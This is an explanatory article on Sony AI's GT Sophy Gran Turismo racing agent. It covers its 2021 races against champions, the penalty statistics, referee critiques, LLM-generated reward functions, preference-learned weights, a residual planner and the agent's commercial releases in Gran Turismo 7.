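At Sarthe the humans led early, after the collision in the first chicane. Sophy Orange, which had fallen to last place, worked its way back through the field and reached Yamanaka on the fourth lap. It used his slipstream to pass him for the lead, in almost the same place where he had passed GT Sophy in July. The two cars came nearly wheel to wheel, and this time the agent did not brake.

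There were few races against humans, but the October policies also consistently beat the July ones in Sony AI's own tests. Those tests do not measure how either version would do against people, but they make it unlikely that the improved result in October was just luck.

### Penalties and warnings

Officials penalised both teams for contact in both events. Sony AI gives totals for the whole July event. For October, Wurman and colleagues give a count for Sarthe, which had the most incidents of the three races.

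| Event | GT Sophy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| July, all three races | Two collision infractions and one warning | One collision infraction |
| October, Sarthe | Two penalties for excessive contact | One penalty and two warnings |

Both teams also received several smaller penalties in October for leaving the course, particularly in the final chicane at Sarthe.

GT Sophy drew twice as many contact penalties as the humans in both events, but the numbers are too small to conclude that it drove less fairly. If each of the six penalties had been equally likely to go to either team, GT Sophy would have received at least four of them about a third of the time. The numbers are also too small to conclude that it became cleaner between the events, since it had two contact penalties in July and at least two in October.

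*MIT Technology Review* reported that penalties were a key reason for the July defeat and that learning to avoid them was decisive in the rematch. Sony AI's totals do not fit that explanation well, and Sony AI did not list penalties among the three faults in its analysis of the defeat. The agents may have lost some places to penalties, but their failure to use their speed in traffic seems to have mattered more.

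Miyazono's comments are better evidence that GT Sophy's etiquette improved. He told *MIT Technology Review* that in July the agents cornered so aggressively that they pushed human drivers off the track a few times, and the humans had to hold back in the turns to avoid being hit off. In October, he said, a GT Sophy car beside his in a corner "leaves just enough space for your car to go through". He compared the experience to racing another person.

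When a driver holds back and prevents a collision, the other car avoids the penalty it might have received, so this kind of intimidation would barely show in the official record. The reward function did not measure it either, because all its penalties for bad driving around other cars required contact. The improvement Miyazono noticed probably owed much to the training opponents and the people who chose the policies.

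He had sounded more positive right after the July event, when he spoke of "a kind of friendly rivalry" with GT Sophy. That remark appears among the testimonials in the scientific article. He made the complaint to a journalist about a year later, when he had a better-behaved agent for comparison.

Sony AI also describes how, at the October event, a car called Sophy Verte tried to pass on the outside, pulled back to avoid a possible collision and later passed cleanly. At the same event, two GT Sophy cars ran within inches of each other at Seaside without touching. The first example is more informative, because copies of the same agent can predict each other unusually easily.

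### How fair the contest was

Wurman and colleagues aimed to make the races fair enough, but did not claim that they were perfectly fair. They used an agent that Polyphony Digital could plausibly add to the game.

GT Sophy had exact measurements of the track, its own car and the cars around it, including those behind. Humans had to estimate all this from the screen, the sound and the feel of the wheel. But they could see a rival's whole car, which GT Sophy's data reduced to a single point. They could also see kerbs and surfaces beyond the track edge, which GT Sophy could detect only by driving on them.

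The humans also had controls that GT Sophy lacked, including traction control, which helps at standing starts. That may partly explain why the July version of GT Sophy started poorly, but the agent improved its starts by October without traction control.

Reaction time is harder to assess. GT Sophy responded in 23 to 30 milliseconds, much faster than a person. After one of *Nature*'s referees asked how the agent would perform with a human-like delay, the team ran experiments with artificial delays, and the agent remained superhuman.

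Those experiments covered only solo laps, where a track map lets the agent prepare for every corner. They do not show how GT Sophy would have fared with a delay in traffic, where other drivers do unexpected things. In the earlier example, a leading car brakes early with a follower one metre behind. The follower hits it at 2 metres per second if it responds after a tenth of a second, and at 5 metres per second (18 km/h) if it responds after a quarter of a second. To drive as cleanly, the slower-reacting agent would have to leave a larger gap, which would reduce its benefit from the slipstream and give it fewer chances to pass. GT Sophy raced in October with no added delay.

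The researchers replied that GT Sophy acted only ten times a second, so the humans' smoother controls offset any advantage it had in reaction time. But their own tests had found no substantial gain from acting more often, so the limit cannot have put GT Sophy at much of a disadvantage.

For solo driving, Sony AI later addressed the referees' objection that GT Sophy did not drive from the on-screen image. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* describes testing a solo camera-based agent in three Gran Turismo 7 time trials, each with more than 130,000 human entrants. The agent beat each track's fastest human lap, doing so on 94% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and 100% at Spa.

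There is no equivalent answer for racing because, in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, the camera agent and the champion Mikail Hizal each raced the built-in AI but not each other.

### Human guidance at every stage

*Nature*'s referees first reviewed the article in August 2021, when GT Sophy had raced in only one team event and lost it. One referee called the results impressive but doubted that they belonged in such a prominent journal. To this referee, human expertise seemed to have gone into everything, including the observations, the reward function, the training situations, the opponents and the choice of the final policy, which did not fit well with the idea of an agent that learns only by interacting with its environment.

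The team agreed that it had relied on human judgement but said this was necessary, because nobody could state the goal exactly when it included sportsmanship, and because the agent had to race people who drove differently from its training opponents. One lesson of the project, in the researchers' view, is that people will have to be closely involved in building any AI system that must respect social norms.

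The reply is convincing about GT Sophy, because when the team tried to leave etiquette to a formula that assigned blame, its agents rammed their opponents. But one project cannot show that all such systems will need the same amount of guidance, especially as this team had very few labelled examples of fair and unfair driving.

The objection does limit how much credit the learning algorithm deserves for GT Sophy's etiquette. Nobody programmed the agent to take a corner or time a slingshot pass, and it found some techniques that surprised champions. Its etiquette depended much more on people, who set the penalties, picked well-behaved opponents and rejected policies that drove badly.

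The same referee would have been more impressed if the method had also worked on another task. Another referee asked whether a policy trained for one track could drive elsewhere. The researchers replied that they had started investigating this, but the article doesn't include a test of it.

### Speed or racing skill

Gerdes, the engineer who reviewed the article under his own name, was not surprised that GT Sophy could set fast laps. He and his colleagues had already built a full-size automated car that used similar information and was about as fast as a champion amateur driver on a real track. An agent with exact measurements and without human reaction delays or control errors should be able to beat people on an empty track.

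Gerdes was more interested in whether GT Sophy could race. On two of the three tracks, it was so much faster than the humans that it needed little skill at passing, since it could drive away once it got in front. He looked closely at a corner at Maggiore where two GT Sophy cars passed two humans at once in July. Kokubun ran over a kerb and lost speed, then apparently moved across to block Miyazono, which slowed both of them badly. Gerdes thought the agents passed them by driving more or less their normal line.

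The researchers disagreed and added a diagram of the corner to the article, comparing the two agents' paths with the line GT Sophy took when alone. One agent followed the humans in, turned more sharply than usual and passed on the inside at the exit. The other went farther to the outside and cut back. The diagram shows that the agents adapted their lines to the traffic, even if mistakes by the humans created the opening.

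Gerdes had suggested a more direct test: racing humans against older versions of GT Sophy that were no faster than the humans. Each side would then be better in some corners, and any pass would depend more on skill. The team replied that it was difficult to arrange many tests with top drivers. Instead, it ran 100 races at Sarthe between two similar versions of GT Sophy and mapped where the passes happened. Most were on the straights, but many were in other parts of the track. These races removed most of the difference in speed, but no humans took part, so they cannot show whether GT Sophy could outwit a person of equal pace.

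The starting grid gives some idea of how much speed contributed to GT Sophy's October win. GT Sophy started all three races from first, third, fifth and seventh. If every car had finished where it started, GT Sophy would have won 88–68. It actually won 104–52, so the starting positions account for 20 points of the 52-point margin. The other 32 came from places the agents gained during the races, and superior speed must have helped with those too.

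In July, however, GT Sophy lost the race at Sarthe despite qualifying nearly 1.5 seconds faster than the humans, because it drove poorly around other cars. To win in October, it had to learn to follow, pass and hold its line in traffic. The team accepted that GT Sophy had not shown it could also plan a pass over several laps against an equally fast rival.

### How much six races can prove

The two events had six races in total, all against the same four drivers. The researchers conceded in their reply that a single race is not statistically significant.

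Some of the claims about GT Sophy don't depend on races against people. The comparison with thousands of recorded laps is strong evidence that GT Sophy was faster than people on an empty track. The internal races are good evidence that the October version was better than the July one. The six races matter most for the claim that GT Sophy could beat champions while driving acceptably around them, but its record of penalties is too short to judge how acceptable its driving was.

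In 2022, GT Sophy raced champions again in public exhibitions in Salzburg and Monaco. According to Gran Turismo, these included a race in rally cars and one on a track that the 2021 events had not used. The agent faced more drivers and more varied races in these exhibitions, but the scientific article's findings are based on the 2021 events.

### A game and not a real car

The first draft described the work as training "champion-level race car drivers". Gerdes objected that the team had trained an agent to play a racing game. In a real car, the tyres wear and change temperature, the brakes heat up and the engine's output varies, whereas conditions in the GT Sophy races stayed much the same from lap to lap. He also doubted that any racing car had ever been driven for 25,000 hours, the training time the draft gave for one agent.

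The referee who had questioned the human guidance similarly argued that learning by trial and error in real cars would be too slow and the crashes too expensive. The referee thought a more honest reason for the work would be the need for better opponents in racing games.

The team agreed that real racing is much harder than racing in a simulator. It wrote that the role of reinforcement learning in future self-driving cars was an open question, and it changed the article to focus more on racing. It defended one part of the comparison, pointing out that automated racing cars also start with a map of the track and have sensors that can estimate the positions and speeds of other vehicles, although less exactly than the game provides them.

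In November, after reading the revised article and watching new videos, Gerdes accepted that GT Sophy had learned to pass and could apply what it had learned to the situation it faced. He wrote that the results showed GT Sophy respected the etiquette needed to drive safely with humans, and set a new standard for artificial agents racing against people. He thought the small number of races was appropriate for what the team wanted to demonstrate.

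He maintained his objection about real cars. He considered the game's physics excellent but more forgiving than the real world, and thought some of the passes in the videos reflected this. He wrote that the team had trained a champion at simulated racing, which was a little different from a champion racing driver. The team then added "Gran Turismo" to the paper's title.

Gerdes kept to this position after publication. He told Scientific American that Gran Turismo was a very good simulator but "gamified in a few ways". In Michigan Public's *A.I. has mastered 'Gran Turismo'* (2022), he praised GT Sophy for choosing the right moment for manoeuvres that can take a human driver a career to learn. He thought self-driving car developers should keep an open mind about what neural networks can do, but warned that they could not simply try the results on a vehicle the next day.

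## Automating the reward and adjusting a trained agent

For the 2021 races, people wrote GT Sophy's reward function, set its weights and decided which of the trained policies drove fairly. Elia Kaufmann suggested automating the third task. In November 2025, Ma and colleagues used language models to do most of the work in all three, though one person still commented on the results.

### From one sentence to a reward function

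Each run of the system starts with the goal to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Ma and colleagues kept the goal vague to avoid hinting at what a good reward function contains. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, also receives an annotated list of the measurements that Gran Turismo 7 provides. It gets no code for how the cars move, so it has to rely on what it learned about physics and racing in training. The system then goes through the following cycle four times.

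1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. It first describes the parts of each one in English, then turns the description into code and chooses a weight for every part. If the code fails on random test data, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again.
2. A filter keeps the five reward functions that agree best with the comparisons made in earlier rounds.
3. Five agents train with QR-SAC, one on each reward function, for a fifth of the usual length. From the second round on, they also learn from the stored driving of the previous round's best agent.
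4. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images, compares the agents in pairs. It receives 15-second clips of both agents along with the game's measurements, and describes how each one drove. From the descriptions of the whole lap, or of its first three minutes, it then names the better agent. Five agents make ten pairs, and the results give a ranking.
5. A person watches the top agent and writes a comment. GPT-4o receives the comment, the agent's reward function and a record of its training, and uses them in the next round.

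After the fourth round, a new agent trains from scratch for the full duration on the winning reward function. GPT-4o writes no comment after that round, so only the first three comments can influence the agent.

The search saves people's time but not computing time. Training twenty agents for a fifth of the usual length takes as much computing as training four full GT Sophy agents, each of which takes about ten days on a dozen PlayStation 4s. Training the final agent adds to that total.

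Ma and colleagues sorted the parts of 200 generated reward functions into categories. Every function rewarded progress, discouraged collisions and penalised leaving the track, and 91% penalised jerky driving. They differed from GT Sophy's reward mostly in how they treated overtaking. About 59% rewarded gains in race position, which an untrained agent rarely achieves, but fewer than 9% rewarded closing the gap to the car ahead, as GT Sophy's passing bonus does. More than half rewarded staying near the centreline, although a fast driver uses the whole width of the track.

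### Ten runs against GT Sophy

The researchers ran the full system ten times and compared it with two reduced versions. The first wrote and trained a single reward function per round, so it had no alternatives to filter or compare. The second kept the search but replaced the person's comments with a language model's.

Each final agent started last in four-lap races against 19 cars driven by the built-in AI. An agent counted as finishing last if it exceeded the time limit for touching other cars or the one for being off course. The researchers compared the final agents with a GT Sophy agent trained with the later eight-part reward.

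| Version | Comments from | Agents trained per round | Within the conduct limits | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | A person | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Single reward function | A person | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | A language model | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The person's comments mattered more for conduct than the search did. Eight of ten agents stayed within the limits with comments and no search, but only three of ten did with a search and no human comments. If the comments had no effect, a difference as large as that between ten of ten agents and three of ten would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. Ma and colleagues also found that without human comments, the reward functions in a run tended to get worse from round to round.

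The evidence that the search produces faster agents is weaker. The full system had three successes and the single-function version had one, but chance alone would give the full system at least that large a lead more than a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. The full system's best agent still performed well, averaging 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 for GT Sophy and 549 for a human expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players.

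### What the conduct limits measured

All these races took place at Lago Maggiore in one model of Mercedes. GPT-4o could revise its reward functions for that track and car, while experts and game designers had presumably written GT Sophy's reward to work across much more of the game. A reward function that produces a winning agent at Maggiore might not produce one at Sarthe, where Wurman and colleagues needed an extra collision penalty.

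The limits on conduct were also fairly generous. Ma and colleagues trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limits at the longest contact time and the longest off-course time among them. Suppose the five agents spent 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 seconds in contact. The limit would be 10 seconds, so a new agent with 9 would pass despite spending more time in contact than four of the five. The two limits could also come from different agents, so a new agent could pass while being worse overall than any of the five.

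The researchers point out that this method favours GT Sophy, which passes by definition. That makes the three wins over GT Sophy more convincing, but the limits are no stricter. The evaluation also kept only the middle half of each agent's 100 races, ranked by performance, which may have removed some of the worst accidents.

As in the tests of the camera agent, contact time is a crude measure of etiquette, and all the opponents were built-in AI. "Ten of ten within the limits" therefore means that the agents touched other cars and left the track about as little as GT Sophy did, but it does not show whether a steward would have approved of their driving.

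One of the researchers wrote all the comments. This person knew the project well and presumably knew how the agents would be evaluated. A player who simply felt that an agent drove unfairly might write comments that are harder to turn into code.

### Which agent people preferred

The system depends on GPT-4.1 choosing the agents that people would choose. To check this, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew Gran Turismo 7 to compare 100 pairs of partly trained agents and pick the one in each pair that better met the goal. At least two people judged each pair from videos, without knowing which reward functions the agents had used.

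| Judges compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video and measurements | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using measurements only | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video only | 63% |

Random guesses would agree with people half the time. With all its data, GPT-4.1 agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with one another. However, it relied mostly on the game's measurements and did much worse with only the video, which was all the people had. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so this gap may now be smaller.

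The 74% figure does not measure how well the model judges etiquette, because the goal combined winning with good conduct, and agents at this stage of training can differ a great deal in basic skill. If one car is fast and the other keeps running onto the grass, two judges can prefer the same car even if they disagree about what counts as a fair pass. A better test of etiquette would use pairs of equally fast agents that differ only in how they treat other cars.

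### Scoring a reward function before training

The filter in step 2 uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, a score for how well a reward function agrees with people's preferences. It needs a set of recorded drives and a judgement of which drive in each pair is better. For every pair, a program calculates the reward that each drive would have earned and checks whether the preferred one earned more. If there are no ties, the score is

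coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs)

A score of 1 means the reward function agrees with every judgement, and −1 means it disagrees with all of them. Random rewards would score 0 on average. The calculation takes little computing power because no agent has to be trained.

In Ma and colleagues' system, GPT-4.1 supplied the judgements, and the filter probably had little effect. They tested how well the coefficient predicted which of two trained agents GPT-4.1 would prefer, and found that it needed around 100 comparisons to predict this comfortably better than chance. Each round produced only ten, so the filter had none to use in the first round and only 30 in the fourth.

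Muslimani and colleagues studied the coefficient in more detail in January 2026, using human judgements. They first asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a program lands a spacecraft on a pad. Six participants saw the coefficient for each set of weights they tried, and five did not. Agents trained with weights from the participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The participants who saw the coefficient also found the task less demanding, although they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

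A high coefficient did not guarantee a good agent. One participant's weights scored 0.68, but the resulting agents never landed on the pad. Another participant's weights and the game's standard reward function both scored 0.62, and each produced agents that always succeeded.

One reason may be that the coefficient only covers recorded driving or landing. A new agent looks for whatever earns the most reward, which may be behavior the recordings do not contain. Ma and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they adjusted the weights of two poor reward functions until their outputs almost perfectly matched those of the best one on recorded laps. The retrained agents improved in one case, but in the other they collided more often, although they finished in better places.

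### Learning the weights from preferences

Since adjusting weights by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues wrote a program to find weights that raise the coefficient. The program has to know whether a small change in a weight helps, but the count of agreements stays the same until a pair suddenly flips. They therefore replaced the count with a smooth curve:

loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(difference in reward)

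Here y is 1 if people preferred the first drive and −1 if they preferred the second. The difference is the first drive's total reward minus the second's. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends.

Because the curve is flat at its ends, pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong have hardly any influence on the weights. If the total rewards differ by 3 in the wrong direction, the slope is about 0.01, compared with 1 when the totals are equal. With cross-entropy, the usual method, the corresponding slope is about 0.95, so the pair still has a strong influence. Ignoring such pairs helps when the judge has made a mistake, but it could hurt when the judge is right, for example if the pair contains a rare but serious foul.

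The first test in Gran Turismo 7 concerned only speed. The researchers compared solo laps by the built-in AI at Sarthe in 19 cars, and a program labelled the faster lap in each of 1,429 pairs as better. The new method usually set the weight on progress between 7 and 8, compared with about 0.5 for cross-entropy and 1 for the default. Agents trained with the new method's weights averaged 270.7 seconds per lap across 552 cars, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default.

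However, the two learned reward functions had almost the same coefficient (0.97 and 0.965), so the score was little help in predicting the seven-second difference in lap time.

For driving style, experts watched videos of 79 races and ranked them from most aggressive to most timid, which gave 118 pairs. The program then learned only the weights for passing and collisions. The aggressive preferences led to a high passing weight and almost no collision penalty, and the timid preferences led to the reverse. The table gives averages for three-lap races in which the agent started last against 19 built-in opponents.

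| Reward weights | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from aggressive preferences | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| Default, most aggressive policies chosen | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Learned from timid preferences | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Default, most timid policies chosen | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

The default weights appear twice because the researchers picked the saved policies that best fitted the style they were testing. Agents with identical reward weights had about twice as many collisions when the researchers selected for aggression as when they selected for timidity. Researchers still have to choose among policies when the weights are learned, a step Sony AI had found very important before the October race.

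The timid reward functions had a coefficient of about −0.27, so they disagreed with the experts on nearly two-thirds of the pairs, yet the agents trained on them were clearly timid. The mismatch probably arose because the program could not set weights below zero. The timid drives probably gained less ground on rivals, so fitting the experts' rankings might have required a penalty for passing. The program could only reduce the passing weight to zero, but that was enough to discourage overtaking.

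These experiments are good evidence that a small number of human rankings can change how an agent races, but they don't show that the method can learn fairness. The experts ranked aggression, and the program could adjust only the weights of two existing terms. Neither term depends on who caused a collision, so no choice of weights could teach the agent to tell a brake test from a careless hit from behind.

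### Planning on top of a finished policy

Changing the reward weights means training a new agent, which takes days on a dozen or more consoles. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to change a trained agent's behavior without retraining it. The researchers applied it to the original GT Sophy, driving alone in Gran Turismo Sport. GT Sophy often ran onto the grass, which is safe in the game but would be risky in a real car because the grip of real grass varies. They wanted GT Sophy to stay on the course and still drive fast.

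They had GT Sophy's policy but not its critic. Their method adds a planner, which needs a second neural network to predict how the car will respond to the controls. At every step, the planner does the following:

1. It uses the policy and the prediction network to work out what GT Sophy would do over the next few steps.
2. It makes many copies of this plan with small random changes to the steering and pedals.
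3. It predicts where each copy would take the car and gives the copy a score.
4. It averages the plans, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and carries out only the first action.

The score for a plan is essentially

score = sum over the planned steps of γᵗ × (new reward + w × log π)

where t counts the steps from now, π is the probability that GT Sophy's policy gives to the action and w is a weight. The new reward is zero on the course and a very large penalty beyond its edge.

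The planner uses the probability in place of GT Sophy's original reward. GT Sophy's training made actions more probable the higher their long-term value. If the policy would almost never brake on a certain straight, braking there led to lower long-term reward during training. The planner can therefore account for consequences beyond the few steps it simulates, without knowing the original reward function.

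Wang and colleagues compared the planner with residual soft actor-critic, which trains a new policy using the old policy's probabilities and the new reward. Each version drove 30 laps.

| Version | Laps of driving data | Lap time (s) | Steps off course per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GT Sophy | None added | 117.77 | 93.1 |
| Planner | About 2,000 | 123.34 | 9.0 |
| Planner, with updated predictions | About 2,100 | 122.93 | 4.4 |
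| Newly trained policy | More than 80,000 | 130.00 | 0.9 |

At ten steps a second, the updated planner reduced the time spent off course from about nine seconds a lap to less than half a second. It used roughly a fortieth of the data the new policy needed. The new policy still could not complete a lap after 2,000 laps of training.

The planner slowed GT Sophy by more than five seconds a lap. For comparison, GT Sophy's largest margin over a champion in the 2021 time trials was 1.8 seconds. Some loss was unavoidable because the grass had been part of its fast line. The newly trained policy stayed on the course even more reliably but was so cautious that it lost 12 seconds.

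When the researchers removed the probability term from the score, the car left the track at the first corner. The new reward alone does not encourage progress, and a car standing still on the course gets a perfect score. Similarly, an early GT Sophy agent pulled over because its collision penalty was too large.

Using the planner for etiquette would be much harder, because a rule about leaving room for another car would require the planner to predict what that driver will do next, whereas the edge of the course does not move. Wang and colleagues already needed an accurate prediction network for one car on an empty track. Their method could enforce a simple rule, such as a minimum gap, more easily than it could judge who is to blame for a collision.

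### An adjustable level of aggression

In July 2026, *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* described agents whose style a person can change after training. The reward function includes terms with adjustable settings, and the agent receives the current settings along with its other observations. During training, the program draws new settings for each practice run, so one policy learns to drive in many styles. The user then chooses a style by changing the settings.

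One version for Gran Turismo 7 can save tyres or fuel, which the original GT Sophy had no reason to do. At the strongest settings, it could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but lost two to three seconds a lap. If a set of tyres normally lasted ten laps, the agent could make it last sixteen but would lose 32 to 48 seconds in total. That would be worthwhile only if it avoided a pit stop that would lose more time.

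Another version controls aggression through two margins, one of up to 2 metres lengthwise and one of up to 1 metre sideways. The agent loses reward when it comes closer to another car than these margins allow. With a sideways margin of 50 centimetres, for example, an agent driving 20 centimetres from a rival's door is penalised for the 30-centimetre shortfall. The calculation uses the outline of each car, so it accounts for a car that has turned sideways.

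This term applies before the cars touch, unlike the 2021 contact penalties, so it can discourage an agent from squeezing a rival towards the edge of the track. It still applies regardless of which car moved towards the other. If a rival closes in on the agent, the agent loses reward until it moves away. Drivers could exploit this, as they could have exploited GT Sophy's early timidity.

The researchers tested the settings at Sarthe in four-lap races between five cars of the same model, and averaged the results over 50 models. Agents with small sideways margins won more often than those with larger margins, whether they started at the front or near the back. They overtook more when they started near the back and blocked more when they started at the front, but they also collided more in both cases.

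All the cars in a practice run had the same margins, so an agent set to be cautious probably had little practice against aggressive rivals. The tests included opponents with different margins, but a computer controlled every car. Human drivers would still need to judge which margins feel fair to race against.

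## What was released in Gran Turismo 7

Players could first race against GT Sophy at home on 21 February 2023, sixteen months after it beat the four champions in Tokyo. Gran Turismo 7 runs on the PlayStation 4 and PlayStation 5, but every release of GT Sophy has required a PlayStation 5.

| Date | Release and mode (PlayStation 5 only) | Tracks | Cars GT Sophy drives | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
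| 21 February to end of March 2023 | Race Together, a special event | 4 | 4 | Fixed choice of cars; Collector Level 6 |
| 2 November 2023 | Version 2.0, in Quick Race | 9, one layout each | More than 340 | Game picks GT Sophy's cars |
| July 2024 to February 2025 | Five updates adding tracks | 19 by February | Rising | As for 2.0 |
| 27 March 2025 | Version 2.1, in Custom Race | 19 | Well over 500 | Some settings locked |
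| May to July 2025 | Three updates adding tracks | 22 by July | Well over 500 | As for 2.1 |
| 4 December 2025 | Version 3.0, in the Power Pack | Not stated; includes dirt and snow | Not stated | Costs $29.99; player must finish Menu Book 9 |
| 10 December 2026 (announced) | Spec IV update, part 2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Race Together consisted of four races. According to Gran Turismo's notice for the event, players could race against four GT Sophy cars at beginner, intermediate or expert level in each, or against a single GT Sophy in an identical car in "1vs1" mode. Small faces above the cars appeared to show GT Sophy's emotions. GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* explains that the agent does not produce these faces, which Polyphony Digital programmed to respond to situations in the race.

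Version 2.0 made GT Sophy a permanent part of the game. In Quick Race, which offers single races with preset conditions, players could choose between GT Sophy and the built-in AI. According to Gran Turismo's notice, GT Sophy was not available in the other race events at the same tracks.

The published figures for cars in version 2.0 probably measure different things. The Drive's *GT7 Spec II Update Adds Cars, Snow Track* put 340 cars at about 70% of the game's total, while Sony AI and Polyphony Digital both advertised 95%. Sony AI (2023) wrote that version 2.0 supported races covering "95% of player car models", which most likely means the cars a person can drive against GT Sophy, while 340 is the number GT Sophy can drive itself. If 340 is 70% of the total, the game had about 486 cars, and people could drive about 460 of them against GT Sophy.

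Version 2.1 added Custom Race, where players set up their own events. They could assign GT Sophy to individual rival cars, tune those cars, and set the number of laps and the rates of tyre wear and fuel consumption. Gran Turismo (2025) noted that some settings might stay restricted.

Version 3.0 is available only in the Power Pack, a paid add-on with 50 races. Gran Turismo's *Paid DLC "Power Pack"* describes a format of practice, qualifying and a race that players can't retry once it has begun. GT Sophy drives the rival cars in all the races, some of which last 24 hours. In 2026, update 1.69 added weekly rewards for completing Power Pack races, according to PlayStation.Blog's *Gran Turismo 7 update 1.69 available today*.

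Another change is due on 10 December 2026. Nelva's *Gran Turismo 7 Reveals Spec IV Part 2 Update and More* (2026) lists "updates for Gran Turismo Sophy", and TecStudio's *Gran Turismo 7 recebe sete carros e Autumn Ring em atualização* (2026) links them to version 3.0.

### Making a superhuman agent beatable

In Race Together, Sony AI and Polyphony Digital handicapped GT Sophy by giving the player a faster car in every mode except 1vs1, according to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year* (2023). Suppose GT Sophy laps a track in 100 seconds and a player laps it in 105 in the same car. With a car that is six seconds a lap faster, the player laps in 99 seconds and can win. The four GT Sophy cars in each race also differed in performance, so a player who could not catch the leader might still compete with one of the others.

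This kind of handicap requires no new training. It leaves the agent just as skilful in corners, so a player would probably pull away on the straights but come under pressure in the bends. Sony AI has not said whether the three difficulty levels also used different policies.

The agent in Race Together differed from the one in the 2021 races. Polyphony Digital wanted it to set a good example, and Peter Wurman told Digital Trends, in *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*, that the team encouraged it to stay between the track's lines more. He called the result "still very fast but a little cleaner".

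For version 2.0, the team also slowed the driver. Kaushik Subramanian, a research scientist on the project, said in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023) that this version was deliberately not superhuman, because the team wanted more people to be able to race it. Another possible reason, which the developers did not give, is that a fixed handicap would have been awkward in Quick Race, where players use cars from their own garages and the game chooses GT Sophy's cars to suit.

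Version 2.0 also makes mistakes. It sometimes loses control in a turn, or turns at the wrong moment and leaves the track. Subramanian said the mistakes were meant to make racing it feel more like racing a person. The team tried ignoring the agent's control inputs at random intervals, which forced it to recover. In heavy traffic, an error caused this way could make the agent hit an innocent driver, so realism may conflict with clean racing.

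In another experiment, the team encouraged the agent to explore ways of controlling tyre slip. In an extreme version, it found something close to a loophole, learning to drive slower by drifting and spinning the car through full circles while still advancing along the track. Subramanian told Sony AI that nobody had explicitly considered this outcome. The researchers later trained the behaviour on purpose and showed it at an exhibition in Amsterdam.

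The team used a more orderly method for a later exhibition, where players could choose among five pace settings. Patrick MacAlpine, another researcher, told GTPlanet that each setting corresponded to a level of tyre saving. At the time, the team would not say whether this version would be added to the game.

In version 2.1, players can handicap GT Sophy themselves by putting it in a slower car or tuning its car to be less competitive. The Power Pack notices do not explain how Polyphony Digital set the difficulty of version 3.0. Players also earn stars for lower finishing positions, so they can progress without winning every race.

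### One policy for hundreds of cars

Each 2021 agent learned to drive one car on one track, and its skill did not transfer. Subramanian said a single-car version drove badly in any other car.

Training a separate policy for every car would have taken too long. Subramanian said one car took about ten days. If each policy needed 20 consoles, as in 2021, 1,000 consoles could train 50 policies at once, and 300 cars would take 60 days for a single track. Nine tracks would take about a year and a half. The team therefore aimed to train one policy on many cars in the time one car had taken, and Subramanian described an agent that could drive 200 cars after two weeks.

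A policy that drives many cars needs information about the one it is driving. Sony AI had about 50 properties for each car, such as weight, horsepower and length, but only some of them were useful for choosing actions. MacAlpine looked for these with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output.

SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In an invented example, the policy sets the throttle to 0.5 for a typical car. Entering the real car's drivetrain changes this to 0.7, entering its weight instead changes it to 0.6, and entering both gives 0.7. The drivetrain adds 0.2 if it is entered first and 0.1 if it is entered second, for an average of 0.15. The weight adds 0.1 if it is entered first and nothing if it is entered second, for an average of 0.05. SHAP therefore gives the drivetrain three times as much credit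 as the weight.

The drivetrain, which determines how the engine's power reaches the wheels, was one of the most important properties in the real analysis as well. MacAlpine did not explain why. One possible reason is that too much throttle in a bend tends to push a front-wheel-drive car wide and to spin a rear-wheel-drive one, so the policy needs a different response for each. Dry weight, a car's weight without fluids such as fuel, was a poor guide to how the car behaved in a race. Two cars of equal weight can handle very differently if one has its engine at the front and the other behind the driver.

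SHAP measures how strongly an input affects the policy, not whether the input helps. The misleading indicator for nearby cars in July 2021, for example, presumably had a strong effect. The team would still have had to train agents with and without a property to be sure that it helped.

Even with the right properties, the agent for many cars performed much worse in the first experiments than agents trained on a single car. Florian Fuchs, an engineer on the project, said the team then searched for a better network design and found that the car's fixed properties needed their own channel. One part of the network processes what changes during a race, such as the car's position and its opponents. A separate part processes the fixed properties, and later layers combine the two.

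This arrangement probably helps because much of racing is the same in any car. A hairpin has the same shape for a hatchback and a Le Mans prototype, so the first part can learn about it from every car's laps. The fixed data then changes how the agent drives the corner. Fuchs reported that the new design brought the agent much closer to the single-car agents, but he did not claim that it matched them.

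Gran Turismo 7 has nine dry tyre compounds with different amounts of grip. Sony AI trained version 2.0 to use all of them on each of the 340 cars it could drive, which makes 3,060 combinations of car and tyre. Takuma Seno, another engineer, said the purpose was to give the game's designers as much flexibility as possible.

Players may see fewer combinations. According to a post in sems4arsenal's forum thread *Gran Turismo 7*, computer-controlled road cars in custom races use only their default tyres or one hard racing compound, whatever the player selects. The same limit reportedly applies to the built-in AI, so it probably comes from the game's settings and not from GT Sophy's training.

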